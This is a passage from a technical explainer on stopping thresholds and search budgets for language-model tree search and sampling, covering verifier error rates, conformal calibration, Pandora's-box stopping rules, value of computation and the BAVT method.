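| Runs that use the budget without accepting | 14% | 49% |

The program accepts almost the same number of correct nodes with either threshold, and the loose one needs about a third fewer nodes. But with the loose threshold, nearly half of all runs end with the program accepting a wrong node. That may be acceptable for a draft that a person will check, but not for a payment.

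The strict threshold depends more on what happens when the budget runs out. About a third of the runs that accept nothing contain a goal that scored too low to pass. The program returns that goal anyway if it has the highest score in its run, which could add up to 17 percentage points to the 44%. With the loose threshold, this fallback could add at most 1.5 points.

An experiment on software repair shows that a threshold without a fallback can reduce the number of problems solved. Iyengar used recorded attempts by a 32-billion-parameter agent at problems from SWE-bench Verified and had a language model estimate whether each proposed fix was correct. With one attempt per problem, the agent solved 32.5%. When the system submitted only fixes that scored at least 0.5, this fell to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct fixes and had nothing else to submit. A program that returned the best candidate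 found would still have solved 32.5%.

The best threshold also depended on the number of attempts. Using no threshold worked best with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. A search can reject more candidates when it is likely to see more of them.

### Why one threshold does not suit every task

The same threshold is less reliable on harder tasks, where goals are rarer. With the loose threshold above, an accepted node is a goal 82% of the time if 20% of nodes are goals, but only 15% of the time if 1% are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to derive the same effect for sampled solutions to mathematics problems: the less often a model is right, the more likely a passing solution is to be wrong.

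A larger budget makes this worse when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose 20% of nodes are goals in half the tasks (the easy ones) and 1% are goals in the other half (the hard ones). If the program examines one node per task, 68% of its acceptances are correct. With a budget of 20 nodes, only 54% are correct, because the hard tasks' share of all acceptances rises from 21% to 41%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models repeated sampling similarly, with easy tasks, hard tasks and a verifier that makes both kinds of error.

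If the search cannot reach a goal, any node it accepts is wrong, and each new node adds another chance of accepting one. With the loose threshold, the chance that at least one wrong node passes is 64% after 20 nodes and over 99% after 100. With the strict threshold, it is about 10% after 20 nodes and 39% after 100. Nodes in a real tree share steps and errors, so the chance usually grows more slowly than this.

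Scores also have different scales. In BAVT, a score of 0.8 means that the model has credited a path with seven points of progress. In the web search, it is an average of judgements, so the meaning of a threshold also depends on how many judgements are averaged. If each judgement recognises a finished task 95% of the time, that task will score 1.0 in 95% of cases with one judgement, but in only 36% with 20 independent judgements. Wang and colleagues found that the threshold needed for a given error rate varied widely among measures of confidence.

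Changing the generator can shift the scores too. Iyengar compared wrong answers to competition mathematics problems from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. For 16 of 19 reward models, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. Tests that can only pass or fail have a similar problem, and they have no threshold to adjust. On a set of short programming problems, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

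A stopping threshold gives little control when the evaluator's scores are coarse. Suppose an evaluator gives nearly every plausible node, right or wrong, either 0.90 or 0.95. Moving the threshold from 0.91 to 0.95 then changes nothing, while moving it to 0.96 rejects almost everything. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found such plateaus when a model stated its confidence in words, and smoother control with a finer score obtained by probing the model. Averaging judgements also makes scores finer. In the web search, one judgement has three possible scores, while the average of 20 has 41.

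### Setting the threshold on held-out tasks

A developer can set the threshold θ by running the search on tasks with known answers. For each candidate threshold, they count how often the search would have accepted a wrong node, then choose the lowest threshold that keeps this error rate below a target. They should replay the whole search instead of scoring random nodes, because a search tends to pick nodes whose value estimates are too high.

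A simpler method sets the threshold by percentile, for example at the score that 90% of correct nodes reach. When Iyengar did this separately for each of the two Llama models, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19 reward models, about as many as expected by chance. A percentile corrects for a shift in the scores, but not for a poor ranking or harder tasks. The percentile should be computed on held-out tasks, because a program that accepted the top 5% of nodes in its current tree would accept some even if every node were wrong.

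A stopping threshold set on only a few held-out tasks can lead to more errors on new tasks than expected. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 AIME competition problems. They set the thresholds on 50 randomly drawn problems, measured the error rate on the rest, and repeated this 40 times. When they chose thresholds directly from the observed error rate, the error rate on the remaining problems often exceeded the target. Adding a correction for the small sample kept it below the target.

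Conformal risk control and the related Learn-then-Test method turn such corrections into a guarantee. Learn-then-Test treats each threshold as unsafe until the data show otherwise. Suppose a developer has 100 held-out tasks and wants to be 95% confident that the search accepts a wrong node on at most 10% of tasks. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of four or fewer errors would be 2.4%, and the chance of five or fewer would be 5.8%. The chance must be at most 5%, so the threshold qualifies only if there are four or fewer errors.

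The more thresholds a developer tests, the more likely an unsafe one is to qualify by luck. If the developer tests ten and divides the 5% risk equally among them, each can have at most two errors and still qualify. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a less demanding procedure, in which the developer fixes the order of the tests in advance and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%. A developer could start with the strictest threshold, loosen it step by step and keep the last one that qualifies.

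The guarantee covers only tasks drawn from the same distribution as the held-out ones. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) tested rules for stopping a chain of reasoning early, using four reasoning models and five benchmarks. They certified the rules to lose at most 5% of questions, counting a question as lost if the full chain would have answered it correctly but the shortened one did not. When they applied the rules to a different benchmark, the loss exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 pairs of benchmarks. Setting the rules again on the new benchmark kept the loss within 5% in every pair.

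By contrast, the corrected thresholds in *Conformal Thinking* stayed within their targets when the researchers moved them between AIME and a set of science questions. This covers only one pair of datasets, so a developer should still expect to reset the threshold for each new kind of task.

One of the chains that Dong and colleagues recorded shows how a plausible stopping rule can fail. The question was how old Allen will be in ten years, and the correct answer is 109. The researchers interrupted the model at seven points and asked for its answer:

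| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A rule that stopped when two answers in a row agreed would have accepted the wrong answer, 99, after 128 tokens. A rule that required three in a row would have given the right answer, but only at the last interruption, when the chain was almost finished.

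The researchers' own rule used a small classifier that read these provisional answers and stopped the chain when its score passed a threshold. At the 5% limit, it saved an average of 22.7% of tokens, compared with 20.5% from cutting off every question at the same certified length. On mathematics problems with Qwen3 models, the classifier saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed cutoff, but it did worse on average on a multiple-choice test. A developer should therefore check that an acceptance threshold saves more than a smaller fixed budget.

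These experiments used single chains or independent samples, not trees. We can learn little about the threshold from the tree-search experiments, because Koh and colleagues varied the depth, branching factor, budget and evaluator but not θ, and BAVT used 0.8 on all its datasets.

### Allowing for repeated checks

A search compares a score with θ at every node, so the threshold has to account for all these comparisons together. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem for agents that follow a single path. Its method checks the scores after each step and stops runs that are likely to fail. The false alarm rate is the share of runs that would have succeeded but were stopped at any step.

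The method first converts the scores so far into a measure of evidence for failure:

M = [(1 − g) / g] × [π / (1 − π)]

Here g is a classifier's estimate of the run's chance of success, and π is the share of all runs that succeed. If g is 0.2 and π is 0.6, M is 4 × 1.5 = 6. To set the threshold, the researchers recorded the highest M in each of a set of successful runs. If 90% of these maxima were below the threshold, it would stop about 10% of successful runs, however many steps they take. The method adds a margin to account for the limited number of runs.

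On questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, the researchers set a limit of 40% on false alarms. Stopping a run whenever its original score fell below 0.4 stopped 60% of the successful runs and 84% of the failing ones. E-valuator stopped 31% of the successful runs and 78% of the failing ones. Calibrating the scores first did not reliably keep false alarms within the limit, because a calibrated score gives the chance that a run with that score will succeed, not the chance that a successful run will ever score that low.

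The researchers note that a developer can swap the roles of successful and failing runs to control the opposite error. This suggests a way to set θ for a tree. The developer runs held-out searches to their full budget, records the highest score of any wrong node in each, and sets θ at the 95th percentile of these maxima. About 5% of similar searches would then contain a wrong node that could pass the threshold.

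This threshold automatically becomes stricter as trees grow. If nodes were independent, limiting the chance of a false pass to 5% would mean letting through only 0.26% of wrong nodes in a tree of 20 nodes and 0.05% in a tree of 100. Because the maxima come from real trees, they also reflect how similar the nodes are. The sample-size rule in *E-valuator* implies that 95% confidence in the 5% limit requires at least 59 searches. With exactly 59, θ must be above the highest score of any wrong node in those searches.

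### Checking a node again before accepting it

Another remedy is to check a node again once it passes. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that taking a majority of repeated, independent checks makes acceptance more reliable, but only if every check is of the same answer. Drawing new candidates until one passes gives wrong answers more chances to be accepted.

In the earlier example, suppose that a node passing the loose threshold must also pass a second check with the same error rates, and that the errors of the two checks are independent. Then 81% of goals and 0.25% of other nodes pass both. The search accepts a node in 58% of runs, and 94% of these acceptances are correct, so 55% of runs end in a correct acceptance, compared with at most 44% for either threshold alone. The second check adds little computation because the program needs it for only about 9% of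 the nodes.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a rule for how many checks to require. If a false claim passes a check with probability at most r, each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/r, and any failure leads to rejection. The claim is accepted once the evidence reaches 1/δ, which limits the chance of accepting a false claim to δ. With r = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, this takes three passes, since 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 exceeds the threshold of 100. The bound r must hold at each check, even for a false claim that has passed the earlier ones.

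Language-model judges often fail to meet that condition, because a wrong answer that fools one judge tends to fool others. Iyengar compared a single judgement with a majority of nine, each from a judge chosen at random from a group of eight. The candidates were independent answers by the 70B Llama model to two sets of questions:

| | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong answers accepted | −25% | +5% |
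| Change in correct answers accepted | +7% | +3% |
| Change in success with 64 candidates | +4.8 points | close to zero |

The majority vote corrected many individual mistakes on the science questions, but it mostly confirmed the error on the mathematics problems, where at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of all the wrong answers. A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. One example is running a program that a language model has already approved.

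## Setting the threshold by the cost of further search

A developer can also set the acceptance threshold using the cost of further search. If each sample has a known cost, the developer can calculate when another sample is no longer worth it, and the program should stop at that point. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem, known as Pandora's box, in 1979. Each closed box holds a prize of unknown size and costs something to open. The searcher may open any number of boxes but keeps only one prize.

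### The price of one more sample

Suppose a program samples complete answers independently and can return the best one so far at any time. Each answer costs c and has a value v drawn from a known distribution. Value and cost must be in the same unit. If a correct answer is worth $5 and a sample costs $0.10, then c is 0.02 on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1.

The next sample improves on the best answer so far only if its value is higher. At the threshold τ, the average improvement exactly pays for the sample:

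E[max(0, v − τ)] = c

(From here on, τ is a threshold and no longer a standard deviation.)

If values are uniform between 0 and 1, a sample beats τ with probability 1 − τ, and by (1 − τ)/2 on average. The average improvement is therefore (1 − τ)²/2, which gives

τ = 1 − √(2c)

At c = 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One in five samples passes, so the program draws five on average. Accepted answers have an average value of 0.9, and subtracting 0.10 for the five draws leaves a net value of 0.80.

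A program that always draws N samples and keeps the best has an average net payoff of N/(N + 1) − 0.02N, which is highest at N = 6, at about 0.74. The stopping rule draws five samples on average, but the best of five fixed draws averages only 0.83. The rule does better because it stops early after a lucky draw and uses more draws on unlucky runs.

A lower cost raises the threshold:

| Cost per sample | Threshold | Expected draws | Net payoff | Net payoff, best fixed number |
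|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Cutting the cost per sample to a quarter doubles the expected number of samples. The threshold's advantage over drawing a fixed number shrinks as that cost falls, because wasted samples then matter less.

A developer can also start from a threshold and calculate the cost per sample that would justify it. For such answers, a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a cost of 0.005, which the developer can compare with the actual cost of a sample.

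If an exact checker gives every answer a value of 0 or 1, and a share p of answers are correct, the equation becomes p(1 − τ) = c, so τ = 1 − c/p. Any correct answer passes, so the only decision is whether to search at all. With c = 0.02, sampling is worthwhile if 5% of answers are correct but not if 1% are.

### Why the rule is optimal

The average improvement from one more sample shrinks as the best answer so far gets better, and at τ it equals the cost of the sample. Search is therefore worth continuing only while the best answer scores below τ. Once the score passes τ, no later sample will be worth its cost either, because the best answer so far never gets worse.

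Both steps follow from general theorems about search in *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014). If a policy that looks only one step ahead would continue, the best policy continues too. If the one-step policy would stop now and in every situation that could follow, the best policy stops now.

The threshold stays the same throughout the search. Money already spent does not affect it. The number of draws left does not affect it either, because the program can always go back to the best answer it has found so far.

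In Weitzman's full problem, boxes can have different costs and prize distributions, as answers from different models or prompts might. Each box gets its own threshold from the same equation. The searcher opens boxes in descending order of threshold and stops when the best prize found exceeds the threshold of every unopened box.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, use an example to show why the order of opening boxes matters. A searcher has a prize of 10 and can open two boxes at a cost of 1 each. Box A holds 14 with probability 1/2, box B holds 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty.

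| | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from opening this box and then stopping | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Threshold | 12 | 13 |
| Average payoff if opened first | 11.3 | 11.4 |

Opening B first is better, even though looking one step ahead favours A. If B is empty, the searcher can still open A. A searcher who starts with A and finds 14 will stop and miss the 18 that B may contain. The difference is small here, but Scully and Terenin cite cases in which it is arbitrarily large.

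*Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) gives a short proof that no policy can beat Weitzman's rule. Imagine that opening a box costs the amount by which its prize exceeds its threshold, instead of c. The average cost is the same, because the searcher decides to open the box before seeing the prize. A prize that the searcher keeps is then worth v or τ, whichever is smaller, and a box opened but not kept adds nothing. No policy can therefore average more than

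E[maxᵢ min(vᵢ, τᵢ)]

Weitzman's rule achieves exactly this. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) calls the smaller of the two numbers the box's deferred value. With unlimited uniform draws at a cost of 0.02, the bound is 0.8, the same as the net payoff above. The proof requires that the decision to open a box be independent of its contents, and this requirement is a problem for search trees.

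### Learning the threshold while sampling

The distribution of scores for a new prompt is usually unknown, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate τ from the samples drawn so far. Their program calculates an upper confidence bound, a number that is probably above the true τ, and stops when the best score exceeds it. The bound falls towards τ as samples accumulate. An estimate that is too high makes the program draw extra samples, which improve the estimate, whereas one that is too low would make it stop before it had drawn the samples needed to correct the error.

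Only high scores can change the result, so the method focuses on them. After a minimum number of samples, it exponentiates the scores and fits an exponential curve to those above the median.

Because reward scales differ between prompts, the method also converts each reward v into an estimated chance that a user would accept the response:

acceptance rate = min{1, 2eᵛ / (eᵛ + e^κ)}

κ is the estimated 99th percentile of rewards for the prompt. A response with a reward of κ or above scores 1, and a response one point below κ scores 0.54. This scaling makes a given search cost roughly comparable across prompts.

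The researchers used 200 prompts, four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. They generated 960 responses for each combination and replayed them in random orders. When both methods used the same average number of samples for each prompt, the new method found a higher reward than best-of-N in more than 54% of comparisons at most of the search costs tested, with ties counted as half. Its net payoff was usually close to or better than that of the best fixed N, which a developer would not know in advance.

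The method is best known for matching the quality of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer generations. This result comes from a variant in which the user sets a target acceptance rate instead of a cost, so it shows the benefit of rescaling rewards and stopping early but does not test the cost equation. In the uniform example, where the distribution is known, the stopping rule reaches an average value of 0.9 with five draws. Matching that with a fixed number of draws would take nine, so the rule saves 44%. The experiments also treat the reward model's scores as the true quality, so they do not show whether people would prefer the chosen responses.

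### Stopping a majority vote

A majority vote has no scores to compare with a threshold. Another sample is useful only if it might change which answer leads. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, stop sampling when there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the leading answer is the one the model would give most often.

If there are only two possible answers and the model gives its more common one with probability p, the program stops when the leader is ahead by at least

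ln((1 − δ)/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p))

votes. For 95% confidence, this means a lead of two votes if p is 0.9, four if p is 0.7 and 15 if p is 0.55.

With more answers, the method requires the shape of the distribution, such as 50% for the most common answer and 20% for the next, but not which answer has which share. It can estimate typical shapes from similar questions. The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of answers grows, so the researchers count the two leading answers separately and group the rest. They prove that when the shape is known, this simplification requires no more samples than the exact calculation in the limit of very high confidence.

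They compared their method with Adaptive Self-Consistency (ASC), an earlier stopping rule that does not use the shape. In a simulation with eight answers and a known shape, their method needed an average of 12.4 samples at 95% confidence, while ASC needed 24.6. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, their method learned the possible shapes from other questions. Across three language models at 99% confidence, it used 23% to 32% fewer samples than ASC, and its accuracy ranged from 0.7 percentage points lower to 0.5 points higher.

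Much of this saving arises because ASC takes more samples than its setting requires. With Qwen-2.5-72B, ASC set to 95% took 5.3 samples and found the most common answer 99.6% of the time. The new method set to 99% took 6.2 samples and found it 99.5% of the time. A developer could therefore get a similar saving on these questions by lowering ASC's setting. In the simulation, the new method still needed fewer samples than ASC for the same accuracy, reaching 97.8% with 14.4 samples against ASC's 16.7.

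Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the most common answer may be wrong. Their rule also uses a preset confidence level. To set that level by cost, a developer would have to compare the price of another sample with the chance that it leads to a better answer.

### What changes on a tree

Kalayci and colleagues suggest tree search as a direction for future work. A tree violates several of the assumptions behind the threshold.

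#### Expanding a node reveals more nodes

Unlike opening a box, which reveals a prize, expanding a node usually reveals only further partial plans. Suppose a program has an answer worth 0.70. It can expand a node at a cost of 0.02, with a 50% chance of finding a promising branch and a 50% chance of a dead end. Completing the promising branch costs another 0.02 and has a 50% chance of success, which a checker would recognise.

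Looking one step ahead, the expansion appears worthless because it cannot produce an answer by itself. But a program that expands the node and completes any promising branch has an average payoff of

−0.02 + 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × (−0.02 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.745

Scully and Terenin treat such a node as a box with two stages and calculate its threshold by working backwards from the last stage. Here the promising branch has a threshold of 0.96, and the unexpanded node has a threshold of 0.88. The program should expand the node unless it already has an answer worth more than 0.88.

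The node's value estimate is only 0.25, the chance that a single continuation succeeds, but the node is still worth exploring because the program keeps its answer worth 0.70 if the attempt fails. A node's value estimate is therefore different from the threshold for exploring it, and a search that expands nodes only when their value exceeds that of the best answer will skip nodes like this one.

*Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (Boodaghians, Lazos and colleagues, 2020) extends Weitzman's rule to trees, in which the searcher can open a box only after its parent. A box's threshold includes the prizes and costs of the boxes below it, as far as it would be worth continuing. The searcher again opens the available box with the highest threshold and stops when the best prize found so far exceeds that threshold. This rule is optimal when the prizes are independent and their distributions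 are known, and a program can calculate the thresholds efficiently. If several paths can lead to the same box, as when a search merges identical positions, even finding a nearly optimal strategy is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method.

A language model's search tree is also unknown in advance. Scully and Terenin describe branching bandits, problems in which each step can reveal a random number of new options. Versions of the threshold rule remain optimal for some of these problems, but only if the branches develop independently and the program knows the probabilities of the new options.

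#### Siblings share their mistakes

Nodes with the same parent also share its errors, so a failure in one is evidence against the others. Suppose a parent has a 50% chance of being sound, each child of a sound parent succeeds 40% of the time, and every child of an unsound parent fails. The first child has a 20% chance of success. The next child's chance falls to 15% after one failure, 11% after two, 7% after three and 4.6% after four.

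If trying a child costs 0.05 and the program has no other answer, it should stop trying this parent's children after four failures. A program that treated the children as independent would still estimate a 20% chance that the next one succeeds, so it would never stop.

*Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) analyses a rule that makes this kind of correction by updating the distribution and recalculating the thresholds after opening each box. The rule is no longer optimal in general, because it does not account for what opening one box could reveal about the others. Scully and Terenin report that a similar rule still matched or beat most alternatives in tests on finding the maximum of functions that take substantial resources to evaluate.

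#### The score is only an estimate

Opening one of Weitzman's boxes reveals its exact value, whereas an evaluator's score contains noise that inflates the winning score. The program should therefore apply the cost equation to corrected scores. Suppose raw scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the correction moves each one halfway towards the mean of 0.5, so that corrected scores lie between 0.25 and 0.75. At a cost of 0.02, the threshold is 0.61 on the corrected scale, or 0.72 on the raw scale, and the program stops after 3.5 draws on average instead of five.

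Noise lowers the threshold because searching for a higher score brings less real improvement. A strict threshold can still make sense for avoiding wrong nodes if a wrong answer does harm, such as sending a payment to the wrong person. The developer has to give such an answer a negative value before calculating the threshold.

The threshold does not need to be exact. In this example, keeping the raw threshold at 0.8 would reduce the net payoff from 0.61 to 0.60.

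#### Workers run in parallel

Weitzman's searcher opens one box at a time, but a program can run many workers at once. Suppose it draws uniform samples in batches of five, at a cost of 0.02 per sample, and decides after each batch whether to stop. The stopping threshold is about 0.77, where the average improvement from another batch equals its cost of 0.10. Compared with drawing one sample at a time, batching reduces the average number of rounds from five to 1.4, but it raises the average number of samples from five to 6.8 and lowers the net payoff from 0.80 to 0.77. Batching is better if each round of waiting costs more than about 0.01.

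Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, include waiting time in the utility:

utility = expected best reward − α × computation − β × waiting time

The weights α and β express how much the user cares about each. At every token, the model predicts both the final reward and the remaining length, using outputs not assigned to any token in its vocabulary. The program can then continue or pause any partial answer, or branch from it. An unpromising answer may be worth completing if it is nearly finished, and a promising one may take too long. When waiting time has a high weight, the program starts more samples in parallel and prunes them early. On mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, the method improved accuracy by up to 12% over majority voting at the same or lower average cost.

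### The value of a computation

All these cases are versions of a more general question: is the next piece of computation worth its cost? In 1968, the statistician I. J. Good proposed controlling chess search this way. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory for search programs between 1988 and 1991. Looking one step ahead, the value of a computation is

E[value of the best choice after it] − value of the best choice now − cost

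A computation, such as expanding a node, running a rollout or rescoring a node, has no value unless its result could change the final choice. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that always choosing the most informative computation can therefore be arbitrarily bad. A program might resolve a 50–50 question about which of two almost equally good plans is better and ignore a 10% risk that its favourite plan fails completely.

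The one-step formula often gives zero even when several computations together could change the choice. Suppose node A leads to success 70% of the time. Nothing is known about node B, so every success rate is equally likely and its estimated value is 0.50. A successful rollout from B would raise this to 0.67, still below 0.70. No single rollout can change the choice, so a program that looks one step ahead stops.

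Two successes in a row would raise B's estimate to 0.75, and this happens a third of the time. The average gain is 0.05/3, or about 0.017. If a rollout costs 0.005, the plan costs 0.0075 on average, because the program runs the second rollout only if the first succeeds. The plan's average net gain is therefore about 0.009.

Hay and colleagues proved that looking one step ahead can stop a search too early but never too late. They also found that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the gain from perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If knowing every node's true value would improve the result by 0.1 on average and each computation costs 0.005, the best policy averages no more than 20 computations. For a choice between a known value and an unknown success rate, as with A and B, the number of computations also has a strict maximum, which is 39 rollouts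 in that example.

One remedy is to consider any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time. Hay and colleagues call this the blinkered policy. In simulations with 25 options, it had the lowest total loss across a wide range of computation costs, while the one-step policy soon stopped because no single computation could change its choice. They also used estimates of the value of computation in a Go program to choose simulations and decide when to stop, though only for the first move in each search. This version won 64% of games on a small board against the same program with the standard UCT rule, when both had 10,000 simulations per move.

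A program can return an answer it has not checked, whereas Weitzman's searcher has to open a box before taking its prize. Hay and colleagues give an example with two options that cost 0.2 each to check. Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances. Without a useful fallback, checking option 1 first is better (an expected value of 1.05 against 1.01, after checking costs), because the program can take option 2 unchecked. With a fallback worth 1, checking option 2 first is better (1.20 against 1.14). No fixed threshold for each option can produce this reversal, so the program has to consider the alternatives together.

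For a single chain of reasoning, a program can avoid stopping too early by forecasting over several distances. Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FORC*, trained a small addition to a language model to predict the probability p that the answer will be correct after t more tokens. With a price of λ per token, the threshold for continuing is

g = 1 − λt/p

This is the exact-checker formula with λt as the cost. The program uses the t that gives the highest g and continues as long as g exceeds the value of its best answer. Suppose λ is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, and the chance of finding a correct answer is zero within the next 1,000 tokens but 60% within the next 4,000. If the program looked only 1,000 tokens ahead, it would stop. Looking 4,000 ahead, it finds that g is 1 − 0.2/0.6, or about 0.67, so it continues if its best answer is worth less than that.

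On four sets of mathematics problems, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the method matched the accuracy of fixed cutoffs with up to 26% less computation. Zabounidis and colleagues let the user set λ for each request, so the same forecaster can serve someone who needs a quick answer and someone willing to wait for a better one.

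## Fixed and adaptive search budgets

The rules above that penalize each computation let total computation vary between tasks. Developers often set a hard limit on the total instead. A program can use that limit only to decide when to stop, or it can also change how it searches as the budget runs down.

### What a budget counts

A budget can limit expansions, model calls, tokens, tool calls, money or time. A tree and a set of parallel attempts use these resources in different proportions, so a method that looks cheap by one measure may be expensive by another. In this invented example, an agent answers a question by searching the web:

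| | Tree search | Five parallel attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches | 5 | 20 |
| Generated tokens | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Tokens generated one after another | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Cost | $0.034 | $0.104 |

The parallel attempts use fewer tokens and finish sooner, but they cost three times as much. The costs are based on the prices in *Spend Less, Reason Better*: $0.005 per search, $0.03 per million input tokens and $0.14 per million output tokens, with ten input tokens for every output token. At these prices, searches account for over 90% of the cost at every budget in that paper.

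The third row of the table matters for waiting time. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) call this number "sequential tokens" in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*. It is the length of the longest attempt when attempts run in parallel, and the total number of tokens when each expansion in a tree depends on the previous score.

A count of generated tokens also leaves out the text that the model reads. In the original Game of 24 experiment, tree search generated fewer tokens than sampling 100 chains of thought but cost more, because the program kept resending long prompts.

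A count of the generator's tokens leaves out the evaluator as well. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting generation, evaluation, verification and elapsed time separately. They approximate the total computation as

2 × P_gen × T_gen + 2 × P_eval × T_eval + verification

where P is a model's number of parameters and T its number of tokens. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter generator uses 10,000 tokens and a 70-billion-parameter evaluator uses 2,000. The evaluator then accounts for a sixth of the tokens but two-thirds of the computation.

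### Width, depth and evaluation

In a beam search where each call proposes or scores one step, the budget divides as follows:

model calls = levels × candidates per level × (1 + evaluations per candidate)

With one evaluation per candidate, 120 calls are enough for five levels of 12 candidates or ten levels of six. With three evaluations per candidate, they are enough for only five levels of six. The tree has to be deep enough to reach an answer, but beyond that the best split depends on how noisy the scores are. In the web search by Koh and colleagues, for example, averaging more judgements per node helped more than searching deeper. Wei and colleagues conclude that using roughly 20% to 30% of the computation for evaluation works well across studies.

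A search that divides its budget poorly can end without an answer. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues gave a Monte Carlo tree search between 3,000 and 10,000 output tokens per problem. With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the search produced an answer, right or wrong, to only 29% of the problems on the smallest budget and 71% on the largest. Accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.5%. On the small budget, the search had spent many of its tokens exploring before its value estimates were reliable.

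The search that merges similar nodes had the opposite weakness. It reached an answer to 69% of the problems with 3,000 tokens, but used only about 2,000 tokens per problem even when allowed 10,000. On 1,308 of 1,319 GSM8K problems, with the same model and the smallest budget, it ran out of nodes to expand.

A program can also decide at each step how many candidates to sample. Cinquin and colleagues did this with the cost equation for Pandora's box. The better of their two versions, which raised the cost of a sample as the budget ran down, reached 71.4% accuracy with 143 million tokens. Always sampling 20 candidates reached 71.2% with 187 million tokens, and always sampling six reached 71.6% with 56 million. Six candidates were enough, probably because the evaluator could not pick out the better steps among the extra ones.

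### BAVT: spending by the share of budget left

Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT) explores widely at first and concentrates on its best nodes as the budget runs down. The language model scores the progress that each step makes, because models tend to overrate their work when they give absolute scores. The program prompts the model to try a different query or line of reasoning if a step brings no progress, and to take one more step if it brings some.

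Before each expansion, the program calculates r, the share of the budget left. If the agent has used half its tool calls and a quarter of its tokens, r is 0.5, because the scarcer resource counts. The program then draws a node at random, with probabilities proportional to

V^(1/r)

where V is the node's score divided by 10. Suppose there are two nodes, with values of 0.8 and 0.6:

| Share of budget left | Exponent | Chance of choosing the better node |
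|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 57% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 95% |

The rule also keeps the program from using the last of its budget mostly on weak nodes when there are many of them. If one node has a value of 0.7 and ten others have 0.3, the program picks the best node 19% of the time at the start and 87% of the time when a fifth of the budget is left. But the weights depend on the ratio between values, so the choice stays fairly open when values are close. If an evaluator gives two nodes 0.90 and 0.85, the program picks the higher one 64% of the time even at r = 0.1.

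If the program has no answer when the tool calls run out or only 20% of the tokens are left, it selects the highest-scored node and prompts the model to answer from there.

#### Results

The researchers tested BAVT on four question sets in which each question requires several facts from Wikipedia. The baseline made complete attempts until it had used the same budget as BAVT, then took a majority vote. They scored both methods by exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer.

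With the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, BAVT scored 0.338 with 5 tool calls, almost the same as parallel sampling with 20 (0.334). With 5 calls, parallel sampling scored 0.194. Five searches allow one or two attempts at such questions, so there are few answers to vote on. The forced answer may also have helped BAVT at this budget, since the researchers don't describe one for parallel sampling.

With Qwen3-30B, which does not write a long chain of thought first, parallel sampling hardly benefited from a larger budget. It scored 0.289 with 5 calls and 0.293 with 20, while BAVT scored 0.386 with 5. The researchers attribute this to the model repeating the same failed approach in every attempt. Some of BAVT's advantage may come from its instruction to try something different, which a developer could also add to parallel sampling.

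They then added the parts of the method one at a time, using GPT-OSS-20B and 10 tool calls:

| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 0.268 |
| Tree, with nodes chosen at random | 0.215 |
| Tree with values | 0.309 |
| Tree with values and the budget rule | 0.388 |

Tree search without value estimates did worse than no tree search, because it spread the budget over unpromising paths. The budget rule improved results almost as much as the value estimates did, although nearly half of its gain came from one of the four question sets. The comparison does not include a fixed exponent above 1, so a search that favours high scores from the start might do as well as one that adapts.

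#### What the convergence proof assumes

The proof that BAVT will probably reach an answer assumes that there is a path on which every step raises the value by at least some minimum amount, and that nothing caps the value before it reaches the threshold of 0.8. It also assumes limits on the number of candidate nodes (N), the range of values (v_min to v_max) and the exponent (α).

The program then picks the next node on the good path with a probability of at least

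p = (v_min / v_max)^α / N

If that path needs K steps to reach the threshold, the chance of failure is at most ε after

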